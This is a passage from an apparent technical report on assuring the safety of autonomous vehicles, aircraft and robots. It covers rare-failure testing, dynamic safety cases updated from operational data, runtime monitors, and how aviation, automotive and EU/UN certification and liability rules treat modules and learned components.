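If the true failure probability were 10⁻⁹, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials would be about e^(−*n*/10⁹). To bring this chance down to 1%, *n* must be ln(100) × 10⁹, or about 4.6 billion. A single failure would require even more trials.

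Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin *t* and 99% confidence, it requires *n* = ln(100)/(2*t*²) trials. With *t* = 10⁻⁹, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials, or 500 million times as many. It requires so many because it allows for results that vary as widely as possible, whereas a system that almost never fails gives nearly the same result every time. A simulator running 1,000 trials a second would need 53 days for the smaller number of trials and about 73 million years for the larger.

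Levy and Perl's sampling method is meant to get more information from each trial by recording how close the network came to a wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores and uses the tail to calculate the probability of an error. On small networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact results. That is encouraging for moderate probabilities, but it does not show that the curve is accurate at one in a billion, where a slight error in its shape could change the estimate by a large factor. Levy and Perl acknowledge that some data do not fit a normal distribution, and that sampling can miss a narrow range of inputs in which the network fails badly. The braking example is a proof of concept and has not been tried on a deployed system.

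A possibly perfect monitor saves a great deal of testing. To show directly, with 99% confidence, that a car fails in at most one situation in 100,000, its manufacturer needs about 460,000 trials without a failure. If assessors accept a 99% probability that the monitor is perfect, and no common cause can make both the monitor and the controller fail, the manufacturer only has to show that the controller fails in at most one situation in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 trials. Retraining the controller means repeating those 4,600 trials, but the evidence for the monitor remains valid. With a learned monitor that sometimes fails, the manufacturer would have to repeat all 460,000 trials on the controller and monitor together.

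## Updating the safety case from operation

Trials before deployment show how a system performs in the conditions its manufacturer chose to test. Once the system is in service, its monitors produce more evidence, which engineers can use both for immediate responses and for slower corrections. A driverless car has to slow down within seconds when fog closes in. If records from the whole fleet show that perception misses more pedestrians in fog than the tests predicted, the manufacturer has days or months to correct the software or the safety case.

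*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) distinguishes controlling risk during a mission, such as one aircraft taxiing along a runway, from reviewing it between missions. Monitors and fallback controllers deal with the risk during the mission. Between missions, engineers can pool data from many missions and assess whether the risk is still at the level the authority approved.

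### The dynamic safety case

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a safety case that engineers keep updating from operational data. Habli's presentation based on that paper, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, illustrates the need with pages from a Boeing 757 handbook, first as printed and then with pilots' annotations. A safety case that relies on the printed procedure may describe a way of flying that pilots no longer follow.

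The method is a cycle of four steps:

1. Identify the weak points in the argument and the variables that would reveal a problem with them.
2. Monitor those variables, using maintenance records and incident reports as well as sensor data.
3. Analyse the data and update the confidence in each claim that depends on them.
4. Respond by changing the system, the argument or both.

Engineers write some of the responses in advance as update rules. In one of Habli's examples, parts of an argument rely on traffic density staying below a limit. If density exceeds the limit, software removes those parts. In another example, if confidence in a claim falls below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence.

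### Indicators and thresholds

Denney and Pai link claims to data through indicators, each of which consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, as in "no more than two failures in ten taxi operations". Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from images. If something hides the runway markings, the aircraft should stop relying on the network. If it doesn't, it may drift off the centreline, and emergency braking is then the last protection against leaving the runway.

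In their illustrative figures, the aircraft disengages the network successfully in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Operators then delay the disengagement to get more use out of the runway, and it fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. The estimated success rate falls to (24 + 6)/(32 + 10), or 71%. Hidden markings also seem more common than expected, based on the same records. Together, the two changes raise the calculated probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵.

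That is about 1.5 times the approved risk, but it falls in the same broad risk category, so nobody may object. If operators then relax the emergency braking too, the probability rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 15 times the original figure and over the limit. Safety engineers call this gradual loss of margin practical drift. Even at the highest figure, there is a 79% chance that 1,000 taxi operations pass without an aircraft leaving the runway, so the record could show no such accidents.

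Denney and Pai insist that the metric keep its original definition of failure after operators change the procedure. Otherwise, late disengagements would count as successes and the drift would not appear in the data.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) sets out how to respond to the results. If every protection works as well as predicted but the risk of an accident has still risen, the design is incomplete. If a protection performs worse than predicted but the total risk is still under the limit, engineers can improve the protection or accept the risk. If the total risk is over the limit, they should redesign the system and, in most cases, stop operating it.

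They also give rules for how a loss of support spreads through the argument. Each claim is green, orange or red. Under the strict rule, a claim turns red as soon as any claim it depends on does. Under the permissive rule, it does not turn red while any of those claims is green. The strict rule suits a driverless car better, since good brakes do not make up for a perception module that misses pedestrians.

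### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Colours cannot distinguish a claim with mixed evidence from one with hardly any. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead give each claim three numbers that add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it, these are:

- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
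- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

A claim with no observations has an uncertainty of 1, which shrinks as evidence of either kind arrives.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use the example of a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so they assign the claim that it performs well enough a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add uncertainty because the test images might not represent real roads well.

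During operation, a monitor takes ten video frames at a time. A frame is bad if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The same formulas turn the ten results into a belief, disbelief and uncertainty for that window, and the update has two steps:

1. Combine the window with the claim, which has the same effect as adding their observations together.
2. Move part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the window's disbelief, and leave the uncertainty alone.

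The table shows a claim over three windows. The starting values are invented and represent good test results that engineers have heavily discounted. The share of belief that moves in step 2 equals the window's disbelief.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| After ten good frames | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| After eight good frames and two bad ones | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
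| After ten more good frames | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Before the second window, the claim has the equivalent of 17.6 observations in favour and 0.4 against. The window adds eight in favour and two against, giving 25.6 and 2.4, so the belief after step 1 is 25.6/30, or 0.85. The window's disbelief is 2/12, so step 2 moves a sixth of the belief, about 0.14, to disbelief.

Ordinary counting would have given 0.85. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add the penalty so that a violation gets attention at once and good behaviour restores confidence slowly. The drawback is that belief no longer estimates how often the network works. If every window had two bad frames, belief would fall from 0.76 to about 0.32 after ten windows, although 80% of the frames were good.

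Recovery can also be slow. With the original test results and no discount, the same two bad frames would cut belief from 0.96 to 0.80, and getting back to 0.95 would take about 750 windows of good frames. The belief value is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for supporting a claim about failure rates.

In a driving simulator, the network missed several cones, probably because some hid others. Belief dropped as a result and then recovered slowly. It rose during a stretch without violations, and considerable uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive. These runs show that the rule behaves as intended, but Herd, Heinemann and colleagues did not test whether its warnings would prevent accidents.

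### One estimate for each situation

A single level of confidence can hide a weakness that appears only in certain conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a system's possible operating conditions into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and give a learned component a separate guarantee for each. Each guarantee is an estimate, with its uncertainty, of how often the component works in that situation.

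The system may be unable to identify which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, one failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method calculates an overall figure by weighting each situation's estimate by how often that situation is likely to occur.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles across eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates moved close to the true rates, but those for rare situations stayed more uncertain. The software was always given the true situation, so the simulation did not test the fractional counts.

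They then applied the method to an object detector, using a public collection of driving images. The table shows its results for people.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
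| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The estimated probability of failing to detect a person in fog at dawn or dusk is 75%, against 35% overall. That estimate is based on only 22 people, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 90%, but even 55% is well above the overall figure. A distant, half-hidden person counts the same as someone directly in front of the car, so these figures do not measure danger directly.

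A few misclassified cases can distort an estimate based on a small sample. If the software wrongly classified ten people from clear daytime images as being in fog, and the detector had found them at its usual daytime rate, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 37%. Herd and colleagues moved evidence between situations in this way and found that moderate errors did not change which situations looked most dangerous.

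In a modular safety case, the perception module's guarantee for each situation could support the planning module's assumptions, which would avoid building one statistical model of the whole car. If planning assumes that perception reports nearly every pedestrian, but perception can't guarantee this in fog, the safety argument would fail there. The manufacturer would then have to keep the car out of fog or add another sensor. However, Herd and colleagues have tested the method only on single components and leave passing results between modules to future work.

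The number of situations is another obstacle. Ten conditions with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data.

### What engineers have built

Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) report that dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications. Their paper, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, looks for suitable indicators for robots that work alongside people. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) propose getting the data from the ground control systems that many remote vehicles already have.

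*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the more complete prototypes, a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. It has one argument module for the whole vehicle and one each for the hardware platform, the operator, the autopilot and a safety controller that slows the vehicle or steers it away from obstacles. The safety controller's argument depends on those for the platform and the autopilot.

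Their software links claims to the engineering models that support them. One claim is that the safety controller switches to a cautious mode when a collision is possible. If an engineer deletes a required transition from the model of the controller, the software marks the evidence as failed. If an edit allows the controller to get stuck, an automated proof fails and the software marks that failure too.

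Wei and colleagues also connected a claim about the sensors to run-time data. Every 50 milliseconds, the software checks that the reported position and speed of an obstacle are within set ranges. If either is out of range, the part of the argument that relies on the readings becomes invalid. The vehicle can read the result and stop, but the software does not control it. The data came from a simulation. A sensor stuck at a plausible value would pass the check.

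Only a small part of a safety case can be checked this often. The software took 0.1 seconds to evaluate 109 model elements and 4.1 seconds to evaluate 5,689. The software may still save engineers time. One engineer took 505 minutes to develop a power supply and its safety case by hand, while another took 87 minutes with the software. Some of this difference could be due to the engineers themselves, since only one person used each method.

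Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, plan a similar system for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot slows down at one radiation level and halts at a higher one. They have built the design-time part of the system and proposed the rest. The design-time part includes a tool that reruns the checks on a probabilistic model and rewrites the matching argument whenever an engineer saves a change to the properties to be checked.

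| | Built and demonstrated | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | Links from claims to models; detection of changes to models; run-time checks on simulated data | Use of the checks on a vehicle at sea |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Verification of the models; automatic rewriting of part of the argument | Run-time monitors; confidence thresholds that reopen claims; analysis of which claims a change affects |

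In the proposed analysis, software would classify claims as valid, invalid or uncertain after each change. Each claim would also have an estimate of the cost of new evidence, so that engineers could decide which claims to address first.

### Following one update through the safety case

Suppose the manufacturer of the example car retrains the car's perception network and changes nothing else. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, in their analysis of an object detector, count such a software update as evidence against the existing argument. The following table combines their argument with the example car's contracts.

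| Part of the safety case | After the update | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: test results and design review | Redo | They describe the old network |
| Perception: the test cases cover the road conditions | May stand | The car still drives in the same conditions, and nobody trained the new network on the test cases |
| Perception: the test vehicle matches the real one | May stand | The sensors and processors are the same |
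| Link from perception to planning | Check | It holds if perception still detects obstacles at 60 m, reports them within 0.3 s and means the same by "obstacle" |
| Planning, braking and the stopping calculation | May stand | The link above still holds |
| Partitioning | May stand | The platform enforces the same limits on time and memory |
| Monitors of software version, miss rate and image range | Reset | They compare the car with the old version, test results and images |
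| Camera calibration monitor | May stand | The new network tolerates the same calibration error |
| Confidence in the detector from operation | Start again | The evidence concerns the old network |
| Records of how often each situation occurs | May stand | They describe the roads |
| Monitor that activates the fallback | Check | It may stand if a proof covers any controller, but a measured success rate needs new tests |

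The last row matters because retraining can leave a controller with mistakes that its monitor is worse at catching, as happened in the driving simulator tests of Terrosi and colleagues. The row on operational confidence is easy to overlook, but CUBICS weights old and new observations equally, so engineers would have to clear the detector's counts themselves. Otherwise, thousands of successes by the old network could hide failures by the new one.

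If the new network detects obstacles only from 55 m, the change has wider effects. On a dry road, the car can still stop from 20 m/s well within that distance. On a wet road, its top safe speed falls from 63 to 60 km/h, so the speed limit used in planning must change. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes safety arguments as a web of dependencies and warns that the indirect effects of a change are often hard to see in text. Explicit contracts make these effects easier to find.

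### Too few failures to learn from

Accidents are usually too rare to show whether a safety case is still correct. Denney and Pai acknowledge this and suggest comparing the current risk with the approved risk instead of relying on either number alone. They also measure how often the protections fail, which is much more often than aircraft leave runways.

Small samples can still mislead. In the taxiing example, the indicator allows two failures in ten operations. If the protection still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, there would be a 47% chance of three or more failures and a 22% chance of at least four, the number that prompted the new risk estimate. The indicator needs more operations or a looser threshold before an alarm is good evidence of drift. The comparison of risks also depends on the model that connects the protections to an accident. If that model is missing a cause,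 both risk estimates are wrong.

### Failures that nobody records

A monitor can also miss the same things as the system it monitors. The cone monitor could count missed cones because the simulator provided the position of every cone, information a real car doesn't have. If heavy rain affects both the camera and the sensor that checks it, the monitor may report a good frame when the car has missed half the cones, and confidence would rise when it should fall.

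Habli points out that accidents are rarely complete surprises. The information usually exists, but it is hard to find or complicated to analyse, or people give it low priority. This is a good reason to include maintenance records and incident reports, which do not depend on the car's sensors. Including them helps a manufacturer prevent the next accident more than it helps the car on the road, and CUBICS still cannot account for a situation that nobody put on its list.

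### Who checks the changes?

If software can rewrite a safety argument, an unsafe system might keep an up-to-date safety case that no person has examined. Denney and colleagues think engineers should rarely update the argument, since having to change it after the system has operated means it was invalid from the start. They would mostly update the risk estimates and leave the reasoning unchanged.

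Most of the other proposals keep people involved. Under Habli's second rule, the problem goes to an engineer. Abeywickrama and colleagues would let software handle low-impact claims and reserve manual work for high-stakes ones. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want every decision recorded for later audits, and suggest that regulators may prefer periodic summaries to a live stream of data, apart from anything the law requires manufacturers to report. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time, to avoid constant changes. That delay is reasonable for revising a safety case, but not for avoiding an imminent collision.

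Software that withdraws support from a claim may stop a safe car, but software that restores support, or raises confidence enough to permit higher speeds, can put an unsafe car back on the road. A manufacturer could therefore automate withdrawals of support but require an engineer's approval to restore it or raise confidence.

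## What certification rules accept

An authority decides whether anyone may use a system, so a modular certificate saves little work if that authority has to examine everything again. Certification rules differ on whether the authority can approve a module itself or only let later projects reuse its evidence, who must check the module's assumptions, and whether a monitor reduces the requirements for the component it monitors. Rushby's proposal for run-time certification also raises the question of whether a decision made during operation can count as certification.

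### Accepting an aircraft's modules in steps

Aviation has detailed rules for modules because many aircraft run programs from several suppliers on shared computers. The main guidance is DO-297, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2005. The European edition, EUROCAE's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA) Development, Guidance and Certification Consideration* (2007), describes the aim as building assurance incrementally until an authority approves the system for installation.

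The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how to apply DO-297 in an advisory circular, AC 20-170. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) requires acceptance at four stages:

1. Each piece of the shared platform, such as a processor with its operating system.
2. Each application that runs on the platform.
3. The platform and all its applications together.
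4. The installation in the aircraft.

The FAA does not accept a later stage until it has accepted everything that stage depends on.

A supplier can ask for a letter that accepts the evidence for a platform component or an application. The next project can then use the component without anyone examining the evidence in detail again. The FAA issues these letters only to US companies, only for components in an actual aircraft or engine project, and never for a complete system or its installation.

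A data sheet accompanies the letter and is much like a contract. It lists the component's limitations, the work left for the integrator, and the developer's assumptions in enough detail for a later project to apply them. The letter covers one exact configuration, so correcting a single line of code invalidates it. The supplier must then apply for another letter and submit data about the change.

A draft revision, the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, also gives credit for technical standard order authorisations. These approve the design and production of equipment that meets a set minimum standard. The table shows how much of the four-stage process an authorisation can cover.

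| What the FAA has authorised | Stages covered | Main work left |
|---|---|---|
| A platform | 1 | Applications, integration and installation |
| A platform with applications, open to additions | 1, and 2 for applications that the additions do not affect | New or affected applications, integration and installation |
| A platform with a fixed set of applications | 1 to 3 | Installation |

An authorisation does not establish that the equipment suits a particular aircraft. The applicant must still show that each component stays within its intended use and limitations, whatever credit the FAA gives.

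The draft also allows applicants to verify applications separately on the platform if the system is "composable", meaning that adding an application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the others. Partitioning is a large part of the case that a system is composable, as it was in Rushby's original argument. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counterpart, *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)*, also uses incremental certification and links it to European equipment authorisations.

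A reused component can include functions that the new aircraft does not need. Lim and Di Camillo (2025), in *Best Practices for Developing Safe and Secure Modular Software*, recommend tracing the component's requirements to those of the new system, which reveals any unneeded functions. The integrator must then assess the risk of leaving them in. For example, the reused code that failed on the first Ariane 5 served no purpose on that rocket after lift-off.

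### A monitor in place of design evidence

DO-297 assumes that developers can produce the usual evidence for each component. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) covers components for which they cannot, such as neural networks or parts made for cars. It applies the Simplex arrangement to aircraft, mainly drones.

The monitor, the switch, the fallback controller and the component that checks their input data must all meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, but the monitored component need not. F3269 therefore lets a monitor lower the demands on another component and transfers those demands to the monitor and fallback. If the aircraft leaves its safe limits, ASTM counts this as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system, even if a neural network gave the bad command.

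The arrangement covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and the fallback can recover from it. Under those conditions, ASTM wants manufacturers to be able to upgrade the monitored controller with few changes to the aircraft's approval. That is reasonable only if engineers have proved that the monitor works whatever the controller does.

F3269 also permits several monitored systems on one aircraft, provided they do not compete to control the same output. This condition would not rule out every conflict. In the example car, the braking and steering fallbacks control different outputs but rely on the same tyre grip.

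Following F3269 is not enough to earn approval. When ASTM wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such components. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues write in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that F3269 and the other aviation standards they review describe what a monitor must achieve but not how to build it. They recommend writing the monitored properties in a formal language so that software can generate the monitor from them.

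European drone rules allow another use for a monitor, because approval can depend on the operation as well as the aircraft. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a drone that fails and falls to the ground once every thousand hours. The drone is not safe enough to certify as an aircraft, but it may be safe enough to fly over unpopulated land. A monitor can then support permission for such flights by checking that the drone stays inside the agreed area.

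### Learned components in aircraft

Authorities are still developing the rules for learned components. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

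In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate with little or no human intervention. ED-324, the industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is still a draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning is due six months later.

EASA (2026), summarising its approach for a conference of aviation authorities, says the amount of evidence should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It also says a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. An applicant who retrains a perception network would therefore probably need new evidence, even if the network's interface stayed the same.

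EASA also expects applicants to plan how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. This monitoring adds to the evidence from development but does not replace it. Schirmer and colleagues explain that monitoring a network's inputs and outputs can reduce the risk that remains when other assurance is incomplete.

EASA is more lenient towards AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. A tool may not need separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This reasoning is harder to apply on board, where a monitor can seldom independently verify all of a network's output.

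### Components designed before the car

Car suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about what the vehicle will require of the component and how the rest of the vehicle will behave. The vehicle's manufacturer must later check these assumptions against the real design.

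Suppose a brake supplier assumes that the planning software will send a command every 20 milliseconds, but the manufacturer's software sends one every 50. Engineers must then change the brakes or the software, or show that the difference does not matter. Private assessors issue certificates for such components, but a certificate is not approval to use the component in a particular car.

ISO 26262 can also lower the demands on a monitored part. It has four levels of rigour, from A to D, plus ordinary quality management for parts without safety requirements. Engineers can sometimes split a level D requirement between a monitor developed to level D and a main function developed under ordinary quality management. They must show that the two are independent enough, so a shared sensor could rule out the split.

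These levels concern faults in the electronics and software. A perception network that misses a pedestrian may have no fault in that sense, because it is running as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by such performance limits.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is based on the safety case. A component can have its own safety case, but the vehicle's safety case must then show that the component's assumptions hold. An independent assessor reviews the argument. UL 4600 gives no fixed reduction for using a monitor, so the manufacturer has to argue how much the monitor contributes to safety. It also calls for manufacturers to collect data in service that could show the safety case to be wrong.

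### Approving a car that drives itself

The global rules that governments adopted in June 2026 apply to the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of motor vehicles "with regard to their Automated Driving Systems". The regulation applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Governments have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so No. 185 could not take effect before about the end of 2026.

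A separate UN technical regulation serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the proposal for it requires:

- a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for managing risk within the company;
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task;
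- monitoring and reporting after deployment.

According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This gives manufacturers more freedom in how they demonstrate safety, but leaves more to assessors' judgement. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) presents the common validation method as a way to avoid fragmented national approaches.

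Approval under Regulation 185 applies to a vehicle with regard to its driving system, so the supplier of a perception network cannot obtain it for the network alone. A manufacturer could still divide the safety case into modules, as Kelly proposed, as long as the modules together cover the whole driving task.

Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Authorities assess the design, audit the manufacturer's safety management and have the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must also report on safety once vehicles are in service. These reports help authorities find problems across a fleet, but the manufacturer must still show that the vehicle is safe before it enters service.

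### How the rules compare

Outside road and air transport, companies can use DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems that DNV published in 2023. It organises evidence under claims about the system, and assurance continues throughout the system's life. The practice is voluntary and does not replace legally required approvals.

| Rules | What receives approval | Who checks a module's assumptions | Does a monitor lower the demands on the monitored part? |
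|---|---|---|---|
| DO-297 and AC 20-170 | The installation in an aircraft; evidence for modules is reusable | The applicant, with FAA review | That depends on the aircraft's safety assessment |
| F3269 | Nothing by itself | The aircraft's designer | Yes, if the monitor and fallback meet the full requirement |
| EASA's AI proposals | The aviation product or service that uses the AI | The applicant, with the authority's review | Monitoring can reduce the remaining risk, with no fixed discount |
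| ISO 26262 | Nothing by itself; evidence for components is reusable | The vehicle's manufacturer | Yes, if the two parts are independent enough |
| UL 4600 | Nothing by itself; a component's safety case is reusable | The manufacturer and an independent assessor | Only as far as the safety case justifies |
| UN and EU rules for automated driving | The vehicle, with regard to its driving system | The manufacturer, with the authority's review | Only as far as the safety case justifies |
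| DNV-RP-0671 | Nothing by itself | Whoever is assuring the system | Only as far as the evidence justifies |

None of these rules treats a decision made during operation as certification. A monitor may switch controllers and a ConSert may select a guarantee, but people must have assessed the options beforehand. An authority could probably accept a ConSert inside one manufacturer's product by approving all its conditions and guarantees together. It is less clear how the rules would handle two companies' machines that connect for the first time in a field, because nobody has applied for approval of that combination.

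### Permission for some roads and not others

An authority can also limit where an approved system operates. For example, if several of a company's driverless taxis entered a construction closure on a freeway, a regulator might bar the company's cars from freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

Such a restriction applies to the whole car and does not state what perception or planning will guarantee, or on what assumptions, so it is not a modular certificate. It is a little like the baler's second guarantee, which allowed automatic baling only away from houses. But officials impose the restriction after the incidents, whereas a ConSert changes its guarantee as soon as a condition fails.

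Restricting the cars by road type is a rough way to limit this danger. City streets have closures too, although a car that misreads one there is usually moving more slowly. The company's cars might crash less often than human drivers overall and still handle freeway closures badly, just as an object detector can score well overall but perform poorly in fog.

### How many systems go through certification

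Certification was uncommon in the best available survey evidence, though the answers date from 2019. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24% of 41 respondents (about ten) said their system had been through certification. Some respondents may have worked on model-based software without autonomous functions.

The standards respondents named were NASA's, a government guide to computer security and internal company standards. The 24% therefore does not measure how many systems an aviation or road authority had approved. It is also weak evidence about today's learned systems, since only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning.

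The answers about reuse are more relevant to modules. Only 19% of 33 respondents had specifically verified the software and other material they reused, and 25% of 32 had found bugs caused by reuse, including incompatibilities. Of 30 respondents, 63% said reuse had raised productivity, but only 37% said it had cut costs. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues asked about reuse in general rather than about certified modules, so better records of assumptions might have prevented some of these problems.

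### Who pays when every module met its contract

If the example car brakes on a motorway for a nonexistent obstacle and a lorry hits it from behind, every module may still have met its contract. The contracts do not determine whom an injured passenger can claim against.

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the car's manufacturer is liable if a defect in the car caused the harm, and the passenger does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that every module met its contract, and the car's approval is not a general defence.

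A supplier is liable if its component was defective and made the car defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the problem came from the car's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. The brake supplier could probably do this easily. The perception supplier might have more trouble, because a court could find that an obstacle detector should not report obstacles that do not exist, even if its contract did not say so. If both the supplier and the manufacturer are liable, the passenger can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves.

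US law varies by state, but the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) gives an influential rule. A supplier is liable if its component is defective, or if it substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective. Building a component to the buyer's specifications does not by itself count as substantial participation.

This rule could discourage suppliers from giving useful help. The perception supplier knows its network best and might have noticed that the contract did not forbid false obstacles. But if it helps design how planning uses the network's reports, it could become liable for integration mistakes. A manufacturer that wants this help may have to offer to cover the supplier's losses.

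Machines connected in the field are an even harder case, because nobody sells the combination. Tractor and baler makers can agree that the maker of the baling software is responsible, but an injured bystander is not a party to that agreement. The EU directive partly addresses this by requiring courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to a product. A baler that is safe alone could therefore count as defective if it responds dangerously to an ordinary tractor.
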